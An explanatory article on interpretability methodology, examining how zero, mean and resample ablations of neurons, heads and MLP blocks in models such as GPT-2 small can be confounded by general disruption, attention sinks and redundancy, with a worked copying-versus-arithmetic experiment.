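Researchers often guard against general disruption with a matched random control, ablating the same number of randomly chosen components. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) describes a case where the result of this control was reassuring but the obvious interpretation was still wrong.

Yavuz asked Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capital cities, each with two lettered options, such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". Yavuz measured the logit difference between the correct and incorrect letters, called the answer margin. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons in two layers by the effect of zeroing them, then tried several replacement values for their activations at the last token of the prompt.

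| Intervention | Change in the margin |
|---|---|
| Zero the 12 selected neurons | −27% |
| Zero 12 random neurons from the same layers | 0% |
| Use values from a question with the same correct letter | 0% |
| Use values from a question with the other correct letter | +1% |
| Use the average over other capital questions | 0% |

Many experiments would include only the first two rows, which suggest that the neurons help the model recall capitals. The group also passed other checks. Zeroing a group selected on the first ten questions lowered the margin by 24% on ten new ones. But replacing the neurons' values with those from a question about another country worked just as well as keeping the originals, even when the two questions had different correct letters. Yavuz found no sign that the neurons carried information specific to the question.

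This is because zeroing changed the neurons' activations far more than replacement did. A typical neuron in the group had an activation of about 2.53 in magnitude, which differed by only about 0.12 from its average on the other questions. Setting it to zero therefore changed it about 21 times as much as replacing it with that average. If the margin changes in proportion to the activation, replacement should change the margin by only about 1.3%, which is close to what Yavuz observed.

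A random-neuron control cannot detect this problem. It tests whether the selected neurons matter more than arbitrary ones. They do, because later layers depend on their constant output, so zeroing them does more harm than zeroing neurons whose output hardly affects the margin. The selection procedure also favours such neurons. Yavuz's initial estimate of a neuron's importance multiplies its activation by the margin's sensitivity to it, so a large constant activation raises the estimate. Yavuz drew only one random group per question, but drawing more would only have reduced the effect of chance, which was not the cause of this problem.

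A replacement control can catch this problem because it keeps the constant part and changes only what differs between questions. Sometimes replacement also has a large effect. In a second study, Yavuz gave Qwen3-1.7B two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. Zeroing the selected neurons lowered the margin by a median of 131%, and replacing their values with those from another question lowered it by 137%. A fall of more than 100% reverses the model's preference. The effect of replacement shows that those neurons carried something that differed between questions.

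The 12 neurons in the first study may not serve all tasks. Yavuz took the replacement values from questions with the same format, so a signal that is constant across those questions might be specific to two-option questions or to questions about capitals. Testing this would require taking replacement values from unrelated text, or zeroing the same neurons on an unrelated task.

### The first MLP block

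Some components provide something that nearly every task needs. In GPT-2 small, the best-known example is the first MLP block, MLP 0. When Wang and colleagues removed it, the model's average preference between the two names reversed, while removing any other single MLP block made little difference. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) identifies MLP 0 as one of the two most important blocks for continuing sequences such as "1 2 3". In *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023), ablating part of MLP 0 also caused the largest drop on a test of grammatical number. A researcher who studied only one of these tasks could easily have concluded that MLP 0 was specific to it.

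The likely explanation is that MLP 0 finishes encoding the input tokens. *Copy Suppression* (2023), a detailed study of one head in GPT-2 small, tested this directly by subtracting the original token embedding, the vector that first represents each token, from the residual stream after MLP 0 had added its output. Across 3,000 documents, the model's average loss improved slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044. Later layers evidently don't need the original embedding if they have MLP 0's output. Ablating MLP 0 removes much of their information about which words are in the text.

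Mean ablation does not prevent this damage, because the lost information varies from token to token. Wang and colleagues got their result with mean ablation. Replacing a component's output with its output on another prompt can be even worse. Guo, Du and Chen (2026) found this in *Beyond Importance*, on a test of factual recall where they intervened only at the last token of the prompt. Among GPT-2 small's 24 attention and MLP blocks, MLP 0 ranked ninth by the effect of zeroing its output, but first by the effect of swapping in its output from another prompt. In one example, the prompt was "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" and the replacement came from "Cologne Carnival can be found in". The correct answer, "Yahoo", fell from first place to 95th.

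Guo and colleagues interpret this as evidence that MLP 0 carries task-specific content, mainly the relation in question (who owns something, or where it is). They found that swaps between prompts with the same relation had less than half the usual effect. A simpler explanation is that MLP 0 may mostly encode the current token, so the swap gave later layers the wrong last word, such as "in" instead of "by". Prompts about the same relation are more likely to end in the same word, so swaps between them would do less damage. This would also explain why the pattern reversed for indirect objects, where zeroing MLP 0 did more harm than swapping its output. Every prompt in Wang and colleagues' templates ends in "to", so a swap would leave the last word unchanged. Changing the last word would disrupt many tasks, so a large effect from a swap is not in itself evidence that MLP 0 is specific to one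 task.

### The first token

An attention head's weights must add up to 1, so it has to attend to something even when no earlier token is useful. In many models, heads put most of this spare attention on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, traced this pattern to a few activations in the residual stream that are often thousands of times larger than the median. In GPT-2 these occur only at the first token.

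Massive activations, which are far larger than a model's other activations, hardly change from one text to another. In LLaMA2-7B, Sun and colleagues set just four of them to zero. Accuracy on standard tests fell from 69% to 37%, and perplexity on ordinary text became too large to compute. Setting the same four to their averages, or zeroing four activations of median size, changed almost nothing. This is the same pattern as with Yavuz's 12 neurons, on a much larger scale. Zeroing massive activations does enormous damage that zeroing ordinary ones does not, even though their values contain almost no information about the text.

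In GPT-2, the attention sink depends on a few coordinates. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) reports that zeroing the weights heads use to read three of these coordinates weakened the sink, while doing the same for three random coordinates had almost no effect. Early MLP blocks can also be involved. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that in LLaMA3 8B, zeroing the first MLP block's output at the first token alone abolished the sink in every layer. Ablating such a block at every position may therefore disturb attention throughout the model as well as removing information about the words.

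Mean ablation avoids general damage only if the average suits the first token. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, studied how a model's answer to one yes/no question affects its answer to the next. In each of 19 instruction-tuned models, Armstrong found a direction in the residual stream that carried the influence and replaced the model's activity along that direction with an average. Armstrong computed the average from ordinary text, leaving out the first tokens, but applied it to the first token as well.

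| Gemma-2-27B | Ablation at every token | First token spared |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, relative to the intact model | 15.4 times | 1.10 times |
| Change in accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam | −23.2 points | −1.7 points |
| Influence of the first answer that remained | 0% | 0% |

Leaving the first token out of the ablation removed most of the general damage and kept the intended effect intact. In the other 18 models, perplexity then rose by at most 1.3%. The mechanism is less certain, because how far the ablation moved the first token did not predict how much damage it did in a given model. Some of the damage also did not show up in perplexity. With the first token spared, perplexity in Qwen3-1.7B rose by only 0.3%, but the model kept its original yes-or-no preference on just 60% of questions asked on their own.

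In GPT-2, a researcher can run the ablation twice, once on all tokens and once on all but the first, or compute a separate average for each position. If most of an apparently task-specific effect disappears when the first token is not ablated, the component probably mattered for how attention works in general.

### Outlier dimensions

A massive activation is one number at one token. Some models also have outlier dimensions, which are positions in the residual stream vector that hold large values at many tokens. Sun and colleagues found 10 outlier dimensions in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, and none of them contained the massive activations.

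Removing a large value can distort a token's other values because of layer normalisation. Before each attention or MLP stage, GPT-2 subtracts the mean of the token's 768 numbers and divides by their standard deviation. Suppose 767 of the numbers have a standard deviation of 1 and the last one is 50. The standard deviation of all 768 is then about 2.1. Setting the last number to zero lowers the standard deviation to about 1, so the other numbers are roughly twice as large after normalisation. The next stage therefore receives a distorted version of every signal, including those for unrelated tasks.

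A component that writes heavily to an outlier dimension can look important only because of that dimension's scale. Mean ablation largely avoids this problem if the dimension's value is stable. The risk is greater with the misplaced intervention that Huang found in existing code, because it zeroes 64 dimensions, and any outlier among them loses the contributions of all twelve heads.

### What mean and resample ablation cannot rule out

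Replacing a component's output with an average or with its value on another input avoids one source of general damage, the loss of a constant, but not others. For example, MLP 0 carries information that varies from text to text and that every task needs. These replacements remove that information just as zeroing does, and performance on the target task really does fall. Whichever replacement is used, the experimenter has to measure performance on other tasks to find out whether it falls equally.

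Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found components of this kind in Llama-3.2-3B. Seventeen appeared in the circuits for all six tasks they studied. Fourteen of these were whole MLP blocks and three were attention heads, one of which was an attention sink. Their conclusions about specificity did not change when they repeated the experiments with mean ablation instead of zeroing.

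The replacement can also be a value the component never produces. For example, if a head outputs +1 on half of all inputs and −1 on the rest, its mean output is 0. Resampling avoids this by using the component's real output on another text, but that output can conflict with what the other components computed from the original text. Guo and colleagues try to limit such conflicts by drawing each replacement from a similar prompt, and they discard results where the change is implausibly large compared with the model's normal variation. This makes gross disruption easier to spot, but milder disruption may remain.

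In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, mean ablation of the selected units lowered accuracy by 7.88% on average, but mean ablation of random units lowered it by 5.82%, nearly three-quarters as much. In *Thinking Sparks!*, mean-ablating either of two groups of heads lowered performance from about 60 to about 50. Testing only one group would not have shown that ablating the other had the same effect.

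Mean ablation can also hide a component that is specific to one task. If a head outputs one fixed signal on every arithmetic problem and nothing on other text, replacing its output with the average over arithmetic problems reproduces the signal exactly, so the ablation has no effect. An average over varied text would remove most of the signal. When zeroing a component does harm but replacing its output with the mean does not, the component supplied something constant across the reference set. Finding out whether it supplies that constant signal on one task or on all of them requires a broader reference set or an off-target task.

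## A controlled test on GPT-2 small: copying against arithmetic

In October 2026, Huang tested the heads of GPT-2 small on copying, the target task, and addition, the off-target task.

A copying prompt lists four words, then a full stop, then the first three words again, as in "apple river chair window . apple river chair". The correct continuation is "window". Huang drew the words at random from common single-token English words. An arithmetic prompt has the form "Q: 7+12=", with both numbers between 1 and 20. Each task had 200 prompts. Huang zeroed the 144 heads one at a time and recorded how far the average log-probability of the correct answer fell.

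### Where to switch off a head

The ablation code that Huang started from contained the mistake described earlier. It zeroed 64 numbers in the attention block's finished output, when it should have zeroed 64 numbers in the input to the output projection. A block with only two heads is enough to see the difference. Suppose head 0 produces the number 2, head 1 produces the number 1, and the projection computes two outputs from them:

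output 1 = 1 × head 0 + 2 × head 1

output 2 = 3 × head 0 + 1 × head 1

| | Output 1 | Output 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 2 + 2 = 4 | 6 + 1 = 7 |
| Head 0 zeroed before the projection | 0 + 2 = 2 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Output 1 zeroed after the projection | 0 | 6 + 1 = 7 |

Zeroing head 0 before the projection leaves exactly head 1's contribution. Zeroing output 1 after the projection deletes part of head 1's contribution and keeps the 6 that head 0 added to output 2, which was most of head 0's contribution. In GPT-2 small, trying to ablate head 7 after the projection deletes all twelve heads' contributions to 64 of the output numbers and leaves head 7's contributions to the other 704.

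Researchers usually intervene with a hook, a function that runs at a chosen point in the model and can change the numbers passing through. In Hugging Face's *Source code for transformers.modeling_gpt2*, the attention module includes the output projection, so a hook on the module's output runs after the projection has mixed the heads' outputs. TransformerLens' *The Hook System*, a manual page for a library that many interpretability researchers use, has a worked example that correctly zeroes a head before the projection, while the heads are still separate.

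Huang ran both versions on the same copying prompts. Across the 144 heads, the two sets of effects had a correlation of 0.057, and the five heads with the largest effects under each method had none in common. Two unrelated rankings of 144 heads would have entirely different top fives about 84% of the time, so the faulty method did about as well as ranking the heads at random. The two methods' estimates of a head's effect differed by 0.067 nats on average. That is more than twice the effect of an average head but only about a sixth of the effect of the most important heads, although Huang describes it as comparable to the latter.

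Faulty code of this kind runs without errors and damages the model, so its output looks plausible. Huang therefore added automatic tests on a small model. They check that the ablation sets the chosen head's slice of the projection's input to zero and changes nothing else in that input, and that removing the hook restores the original output exactly. Other researchers could easily adopt these tests, and a published head ablation is hard to trust without a similar check.

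### A task at the floor and a task near the ceiling

GPT-2 small can copy but it cannot add. The intact model got 199 of the 200 copying prompts right (99.5%) and none of the arithmetic prompts. (With no successes in 200 attempts, its true accuracy on such sums could still be as high as about 1.5%.)

Accuracy cannot measure damage to arithmetic here, because it is already near 0% before any ablation and cannot fall further. If an ablation damaged the whole model and halved its copying accuracy, the specificity contrast in accuracy would be about 50 percentage points in favour of copying. The ablation would seem to have spared arithmetic and would therefore look specific to copying, even though the damage was general.

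When accuracy is near its ceiling, it can show a large loss in performance but may miss a moderate one. The intact model's average log-probability on copying was −0.83 nats, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 44% for the correct word. A loss of 0.41 nats would lower that to about 29%, and the correct word could still be the model's top choice. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that accuracy can hide components that contribute to an answer without deciding it, and they recommend continuous measures because these reflect partial contributions.

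How much damage an answer can withstand depends on its margin, the gap in log-probability between the right answer and the best wrong one. Wang and Bagci (*Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, 2026) damaged eight newer models in seven ways, including adding noise, removing layers and compressing the weights. In every model, tasks with thinner margins tended to fail earlier. Within a model, different kinds of random damage also made short-answer tasks fail in nearly the same order (median correlation 0.90). So general damage can produce large, repeatable differences between tasks. Scoring can add to these differences. Wang and Bagci note that earlier studies disagree about which abilities damaged models lose first. The tasks those studies called fragile usually required the model to write the exact answer, while those called robust were usually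 multiple choice, where guessing scores 25–50%.

Huang avoids the numerical problem by using log-probability, which can still fall when accuracy is 0%. But such a fall is hard to interpret. The intact model's average log-probability on arithmetic was −7.44 nats, so it typically gave the correct sum a probability of about 1 in 1,700. An ablation that lowers this further cannot have removed an ability to add, because the model had none. It may have made the model less likely to produce a number at all, or less sensitive to the format of the prompt.

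GPT-2 small also starts further above chance on copying than on arithmetic. If each answer takes one token, guessing uniformly among the model's 50,257 tokens would score about −10.8 nats on both tasks. Before ablation, GPT-2 small scores 10.0 nats above that level on copying but only 3.4 nats above it on arithmetic. An ablation that pushed the whole model towards guessing could therefore lower the copying score more, even if its effect were not specific to copying. This is one reason to compare a head's contrast with those of other heads and not just with zero.

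### Choosing heads on one half of the prompts

To avoid crediting heads that rank highly only by luck, Huang split the copying prompts in two before measuring any head. Huang chose the five heads with the largest effects on the 100 prompts in the discovery half, then measured those heads on the other 100.

The five heads were L0H0, L0H7, L0H10, L1H3 and L11H0. On the held-out half, zeroing one of them raised the loss by 0.412 nats on average (95% confidence interval 0.353 to 0.474). The rankings of all 144 heads on the two halves correlated at 0.974, so the selection evidently depended little on chance.

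Both halves came from the same generator, though, so the held-out prompts test only whether the effect extends to new combinations of words. In every prompt, the answer is the fourth word and the model has to produce it after the eighth token. A head that always attended to the fourth position would help just as much as one that recognised the repetition, and testing on new words in the same format could not distinguish the two.

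Dahiya and Blondin (2026) separated their data more strictly in *Copying Before Suppression*, a study of name-copying heads in Pythia language models. The models were early in training and tended to complete "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "John". Dahiya and Blondin chose the heads on one set of prompts and computed average outputs on a second. They then used a third set, which shared neither names nor sentence templates with the second, to measure the effect of replacing the heads' outputs with those averages. This shifted all four models they tested towards the correct name.

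Dahiya and Blondin then changed only the information that these heads read at the first mention of "John", as if a different name had been there. The heads' contribution moved towards the new name. This is good evidence that the heads carry the identity of a name, which zeroing alone could not have supported, but it does not show that they matter less for other tasks.

### A thousand random groups

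An effect of 0.412 nats is hard to interpret without comparing it to the effects of other heads. Huang therefore drew 1,000 random groups of five heads from all 144, and another 1,000 groups matched by layer. Like the selected group, each layer-matched group had three heads from layer 0, one from layer 1 and one from layer 11, but it could not include any of the selected heads.

| Heads | Mean loss on held-out copying prompts (nats) | Middle 90% of groups |
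|---|---|---|
| Selected | 0.412 | – |
| Random | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 |
| Layer-matched | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 |

None of the 2,000 control groups reached 0.412. The controls needed no further runs of the model, because each group's score is the average of five single-head effects that Huang had already measured. The 0.412 is also an average of five separate ablations, each done with the other 143 heads working normally.

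To turn such a comparison into a probability, Huang counts the number of draws, k, that match or exceed the selected group's score, and divides as follows, where B is the number of draws:

p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

With k = 0 and B = 1,000, p is 1/1,001, or about 0.001. This is the smallest value that 1,000 draws can give, so it does not mean that the true probability is exactly one in a thousand. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, explain why the simpler formula k/B is wrong. If the selected group were no different from the random ones, k would be equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to B. It would therefore be 0 in about one of every B + 1 experiments, and k/B would give a probability of zero each time. In their example of testing 30,000 genes with 1,000 random draws each, about 30 genes would get a probability of exactly zero even if none had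 a real effect, and no later correction for multiple testing could remove them. Researchers who test thousands of neurons or learned features one by one face the same risk.

The result of p = 0.001 shows that the selected heads' importance for copying is large and repeatable, but not that they matter more for copying than for other tasks. These five heads had the largest effects on the discovery half, and the ranking hardly changed on the held-out half, so almost none of the about 481 million possible groups of five from the model's 144 heads could have had a larger effect. The same would be true in any model where some heads reliably matter more than others, even if the important heads served every task equally.

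*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists this kind of gap between what a researcher measures and what they claim among common failures. Its title refers to a 2009 brain-scanning study in which standard analyses found regions of a dead salmon's brain that seemed to respond to social emotions. The paper recommends comparing each finding with an explicit alternative, such as the same network with random weights. Which alternative is useful depends on the claim. A claim of specificity requires a distribution of contrasts from the random groups, which Huang also computed.

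### How much of the damage was specific to copying

The selected heads had a specificity contrast of 0.139 nats, which is their effect on copying minus their effect on arithmetic. Their effect on arithmetic must therefore have been

0.412 − 0.139 = 0.273 nats

About two-thirds of the damage on copying thus also appeared on arithmetic. By the same subtraction, an average head's effect on arithmetic was about 0.018 nats. The selected heads had about 15 times that effect, although Huang had not used arithmetic to choose them.

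The random groups had an average contrast of 0.011 nats, and the middle 90% ranged from −0.130 to 0.163. The selected group's contrast of 0.139 lies inside that range. Of the 1,000 random groups, 77 had a contrast at least as large, which gives a probability of 0.078.

Huang committed in advance to a single larger rerun, with 500 prompts per task, and to reporting it whatever the outcome. Ablating the selected heads again damaged copying far more than ablating either set of controls (p = 0.001 for both), but the contrast fell to 0.056 nats and its p-value rose to 0.274. Huang concludes that the evidence for specificity in GPT-2 small is not robust.

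The rerun showed how unstable the first contrast was. Adding more prompts makes the estimate for each head more precise, but it doesn't reduce the true differences in contrast among GPT-2 small's 144 heads. If one random group in ten really has a contrast as large as the selected group's, the probability will settle near 0.1 however many prompts the experimenter runs.

Using arithmetic as the control makes a task-specific head harder to detect. The middle 90% of random groups spans 0.293 nats for the contrast, twice the 0.146 nats for copying alone. The effects on arithmetic must therefore vary between heads at least about as much as the effects on copying. Much of the variation that could hide a specific head comes from a task the model cannot perform.

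A high probability in this test also does not mean that the contrast is zero. The selected heads may well affect copying a little more than arithmetic, as they did in both runs. The test compares their contrast with that of random groups of heads, and in GPT-2 small the difference was not large enough to rule out chance.

### DistilGPT2 gives a clearer answer

Huang repeated the original experiment on DistilGPT2. The model got 90.0% of copying prompts right and, like its teacher, GPT-2 small, none of the arithmetic prompts. The five heads with the largest effects on the discovery half were L0H1, L0H7, L0H9, L3H2 and L5H0. The table compares the two models. Its last two columns are calculated from the published figures by subtraction and division.

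| | Loss on copying (nats) | Specificity contrast | Loss on arithmetic | Arithmetic loss as a share of copying loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, selected heads | 0.412 | 0.139 | 0.273 | 66% |
| GPT-2 small, random heads | 0.029 | 0.011 | 0.018 | 62% |
| DistilGPT2, selected heads | 0.586 | 0.492 | 0.094 | 16% |
| DistilGPT2, random heads | 0.080 | 0.023 | 0.057 | 71% |

In GPT-2 small, ablating the five selected heads did much more damage than ablating random heads did on average, but the damage was split between copying and arithmetic in about the same proportion. The shares for random heads are rough because each is a ratio of two small numbers. Still, the simplest reading is that the five heads are important in general, so ablating them hurts copying along with other tasks.

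In DistilGPT2, only 16% of the loss also appeared on arithmetic. The selected heads affected arithmetic about 1.6 times as much as average heads did, compared with 15 times in GPT-2 small. The selected heads' contrast was 0.492 nats, more than double the random groups' 95th percentile, and none of the 1,000 random groups matched it (p = 0.001).

The clear positive result in DistilGPT2 shows that the procedure can detect a large difference between tasks, which makes the weak result for GPT-2 small more informative. But as in the GPT-2 small experiment, arithmetic is the only control and is at the floor. The N = 500 rerun covered only GPT-2 small, where the contrast fell by more than half. A similar fall in DistilGPT2 would leave a contrast of about 0.2 nats, which would no longer stand out so clearly from the random groups.

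### What the design leaves open

The experiment supports the claim that several heads in GPT-2 small, most of them early ones, are important for copying. Zeroing any one of them makes the model noticeably worse at copying four-word lists, and the effect holds on new lists. The experiment doesn't settle whether any of these heads is specific to copying, and several features of its design make that hard to determine.

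The test averages over five heads, so it gives little information about any one of them. A single head with a contrast of 0.695 nats and four heads with contrasts of zero would give the same average of 0.139. In DistilGPT2, one or two very specific heads could also account for most of the group's contrast. The per-head contrasts would show whether a few heads produce the average, and computing them requires no new measurements.

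The heads' positions also make general disruption likely. Four of the five are in the first two layers, and three are in layer 0, where their output feeds directly into MLP 0, the block that seems to finish encoding the words for the rest of the model. Removing an early head can therefore disturb nearly every later computation. Elhage and colleagues found that induction heads form only in models with at least two attention layers, so a layer-0 head cannot be one. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) identifies GPT-2's strongest induction heads by their attention, and none of the five is among them.

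Ablating early heads may be more disruptive in general, so it makes sense to compare the contrast with that for other heads in the same layers. Huang makes that comparison for the effect on copying but compares the contrast only with random heads from the whole model. Ablating most of those random heads also does very little harm. A control that does similar damage would be more informative, but few or none of the other heads may be disruptive enough when ablated, so a researcher might have to weaken several at once.

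Huang used only zero ablation and names this as a limitation. It matters especially in GPT-2, where components' average outputs are often far from zero. *The Readout Shortcut* (Liu, 2026) reports that in Gemma-2-2B, when the model had to give the final answer to a worked arithmetic problem, zeroing head L14H4 lowered accuracy by 19.4 percentage points, but replacing its output with its average (mean ablation) lowered it by only 0.5. If any of the five heads in GPT-2 small behaves like that, its 0.412 nats could mostly come from removing a constant. Mean ablation could then give a lower loss than zero ablation on copying, arithmetic or both, and there is no way to predict how the contrast between the two tasks would change.

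The off-target task is the weakest part of the design. Performance on arithmetic is at the floor even before ablation, and the task differs from copying in almost every way, including the format of the prompt, the kind of answer and perhaps its length. Length matters because Huang sums log-probabilities over all the tokens of an answer. A copied word is always one token, so if some arithmetic answers were two tokens, the sum would inflate the loss on arithmetic and shrink the contrast. The large difference in starting levels also makes the result depend on the scale. On a scale of raw probability, ablating the selected heads would typically lower the probability of the correct answer by about 15 percentage points for copying and about a hundredth of a point for arithmetic, which would make the contrast look enormous.

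A better control task would have one-word answers that GPT-2 small gets right about as confidently as it copies, such as the next day in a list of weekdays. A researcher could also use the existing data to run the reverse test, choosing the five heads with the largest effects on arithmetic and measuring how much they matter for copying. This test could reveal a strict double dissociation if the model could do both tasks, but because GPT-2 small fails at the arithmetic, it would mostly identify heads that make numbers more or less likely.

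### A feature that predicted failure

Single learned features can be misleading in a similar way. Researchers find these features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to represent a model's internal activity as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) searched a published dictionary of 24,576 features for layer 8 of GPT-2 small to find those that were more active when the model failed at indirect object identification.

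The test used 300 sentences, of which GPT-2 small completed 239 correctly. Feature 17,491 gave the strongest signal, with an average activation of 10.28 on failures and 0.18 on successes. Its automatically generated label refers to cryptographic keys, but it was active on sentences where one person gave another "the keys", one of eight objects in the test sentences. The model failed on 42 of the 45 sentences with keys but on only 19 of the other 255.

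If "keys" interferes with choosing a name by bringing up the idea of encryption, removing the feature should improve the model's answers. When Moghadasi and Ghaderi subtracted the feature's contribution at every token, accuracy on the sentences with keys fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, or from three correct answers to two. Accuracy on the other sentences did not change.

They also generated new sets of sentences from four other random seeds. The failures on keys persisted, at rates between 75.0% and 93.3% across all five sets, but feature 17,491 was the strongest predictor only in the original set. In the other four sets, the strongest predictor was one of three other features. The dictionary was the same throughout, so only the choice of sentences caused this instability. Training a new dictionary adds another source of instability. A forum post on Gemma-2-2B, *zero and mean ablation disagree about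 which head drives this 1*, describes training three dictionaries from different seeds. The features were numbered differently each time, although each dictionary had a prominent feature that responded to the second occurrence of a recent word or phrase.

The failed ablation rules out only the simplest explanation. Moghadasi and Ghaderi counted an answer as correct only if the model's first word was the right name, so the ablation could have made that name more likely without changing the score. Some failures may not involve a wrong name, since "the" can naturally follow "gave the keys to". Measuring log-probability and logit difference would help separate these possibilities.

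Other features may also have carried the same signal. Moghadasi and Ghaderi trained a simple classifier to predict failures from the entire residual stream at layer 8. Given one sentence the model got wrong and one it got right, the classifier rated the first as riskier 93% of the time, compared with 84% for a classifier that used only feature 17,491. Removing that feature therefore left later layers with plenty of information about the model's failures.

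## Single heads, groups of heads and self-repair

Attention heads can also carry overlapping information. If several heads can each supply what a task requires, ablating one does little harm, and only ablating them together makes performance collapse. A head can therefore contribute a lot in the intact model and still have an ablation effect near zero. This overlap also distorts tests of specificity that compare ablation effects across tasks, because a head may have a substitute on one task but not on another.

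### Two heads that each score zero

Suppose heads P and Q both find the word that a model should copy, and the later layers need it from only one of them. The scores below are invented.

| Heads ablated | Log-probability of the correct word | Ablation effect (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | – |
| P | −1 | 0 |
| Q | −1 | 0 |
| P and Q | −5 | 4 |

An experimenter who ablates one head at a time will give both heads a score of zero and miss a loss of 4 nats. The missing amount is the interaction between the two heads:

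I(P, Q) = E({P, Q}) − E(P) − E(Q) = 4 − 0 − 0 = 4

The interaction is positive here because the heads can substitute for each other. It is negative when heads work in series. If P and Q each had no effect without the other, removing either or both would reduce performance by 4 nats, and the interaction would be 4 − 4 − 4 = −4.

Now suppose that removing P worsens performance on an unrelated task by 0.1 nats through general disruption. The specificity contrast for P is then 0 − 0.1 = −0.1 nats, so P looks slightly more important for the unrelated task, although it does nothing useful there.

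Substitutes can also make a head that serves both tasks look specific to one. Suppose head R contributes 0.5 nats to each of two tasks and, when R is ablated, a later head compensates for 0.4 nats on the second task only. Ablating R then lowers performance by 0.5 nats on the first task and 0.1 on the second. The contrast of 0.4 nats correctly describes the effect of removing R, but in the intact model R contributes equally to both tasks.

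### Induction heads and previous-token heads

Copying needs two kinds of head that work in series. An example of copying is Huang's prompt "apple river chair window . apple river chair", which the model should continue with "window".

1. At "window", a previous-token head attends one position back, to "chair", and adds a record of it to the residual stream. The position of "window" now holds the information that "chair" came just before.
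2. At the second "chair", an induction head looks for an earlier position whose previous token was "chair". It finds "window", attends to it and raises its logit.

Losing a head of either kind would stop this process if the model had only one of that kind, but might not matter much if it had several.

Single-head ablations were part of the early case for induction heads. In 2022 Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 head ablations on models at many stages of training. They measured how much better each model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In small models made only of attention layers, almost all of that improvement seemed to come from induction heads. They considered the evidence weaker for small models with MLP blocks, and did not ablate heads in their largest models. They also warned that when two heads do similar things, removing one at a time can hide the importance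 of both.

### Thirty heads in GPT-2 small

In August 2026, Richard Zhe Wang compared single heads with groups in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*. Each test prompt consists of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy of them. The model cannot predict the first block, but it can predict the second by copying. The measure, called the induction gain, is the difference between the two:

G = average loss on the first block − average loss on the second block

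In intact GPT-2 small, the losses are 12.61 and 0.21 nats, so the gain is 12.40. The result of an ablation is the share of this gain that it removes.

Richard Wang chose the groups without using ablation effects. The five induction heads (L5H1, L5H5, L6H9, L7H2 and L7H10) are those that attend most strongly from a repeated token to the token that followed its first occurrence. The larger group comes from the model's weights. For each pair of heads in different layers, a coefficient measures how well the directions in which the earlier head writes match those from which the later head reads:

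C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

Here W is the earlier head's output matrix, R is one of the later head's input matrices, and the bars denote a matrix's overall size. C² would average 1/768 in GPT-2 small if the directions were random. Richard Wang linked the pairs of heads with unusually high values and used a clustering algorithm to divide the linked heads into communities. One community of 30 heads contained all five induction heads.

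The next table gives the results of mean ablation. "Ordinary text" is a sample from the Pile, a large collection of documents. The last column is the gain lost, in nats, divided by the rise in loss on ordinary text, calculated from the rounded figures.

| Heads ablated | Number | Gain lost | Gain lost with matched random sets (median) | Rise in loss on ordinary text (nats) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
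| Previous-token head L4H11 | 1 | 1.9% | 0.1% | 0.03 | 8 |
| Induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.5% | 0.09 | 84 |
| Rest of the community, except L4H11 | 24 | 13.5% | 5.6% | 0.21 | 8 |
| Rest of the community, with L4H11 | 25 | 72.9% | 2.8% | 0.31 | 29 |
| Whole community | 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% | 0.51 | 23 |

Ablating L4H11 alone reduces copying by only 1.9%, and ablating the other 24 heads without it reduces copying by 13.5%. Ablating all 25 together reduces it by 72.9%, so the interaction is 72.9 − 1.9 − 13.5 = 57.5 percentage points. Some of the 24 heads can probably supply the same information as L4H11. One candidate is L2H2, since Wang and colleagues found that L2H2 and L4H11 attend to the previous token more strongly than any other heads in the model.

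A different division of the same 30 heads gives a negative interaction. Ablating the five induction heads alone causes a 60.8% loss, and ablating the other 25 alone causes a 72.9% loss. These add up to far more than the 94.7% loss from ablating all 30. We would expect this if many of the 25 affect the task by passing information to the induction heads. Whether "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts" is true of this community therefore depends on how the researcher divides it.

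The percentages also depend on the logarithmic scale. Ablating the five induction heads raised the loss on the second block from 0.21 to 7.65 nats, which lowered the typical probability of the correct token from 81% to about 0.05%. Copying has almost stopped when measured by probability, although the reduction is only 60.8% on the logarithmic scale.

None of these five heads is among Huang's top five. Self-repair or redundancy could explain this, because Huang ranks heads by the effect of ablating each one alone, which favours heads that nothing else can replace. The two experiments also used different prompts and ablation methods, so the comparison is only suggestive. But a search that ranks heads one at a time may select the heads whose ablation causes the most general disruption and miss those that do the copying.

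The ordinary-text column suggests that damage to copying is much greater than general damage, particularly for the five induction heads. If anything, it overstates general damage, because ordinary text also contains repeated phrases that induction heads help to predict. But the two ablations may not have removed the same information, because Richard Wang took the heads' replacement averages from repeated random tokens when measuring copying and from Pile text when measuring ordinary loss.

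The random controls are convincing mainly because the gaps are large. With only five random sets per comparison, the p-value can't be lower than 1/6. But ablating one random set of 24 heads destroyed 36.1% of the gain, more than ablating the community's 24 heads did.

Neurons can also have an effect as a group that they hardly have individually. Richard Wang ranked GPT-2 small's neurons by how strongly their weights feed the induction heads. Ablating the top 100 removed 0.6% of the gain, but ablating the top 1,000 removed 19.5%, compared with 0.1% for matched random neurons. Ablating the selected neurons raised loss on ordinary text by 0.11 nats, and ablating the random ones raised it by 0.05, so about half of the rise is what one would expect from removing any 1,000 neurons in the same layers.

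### Larger models and GPT-Neo

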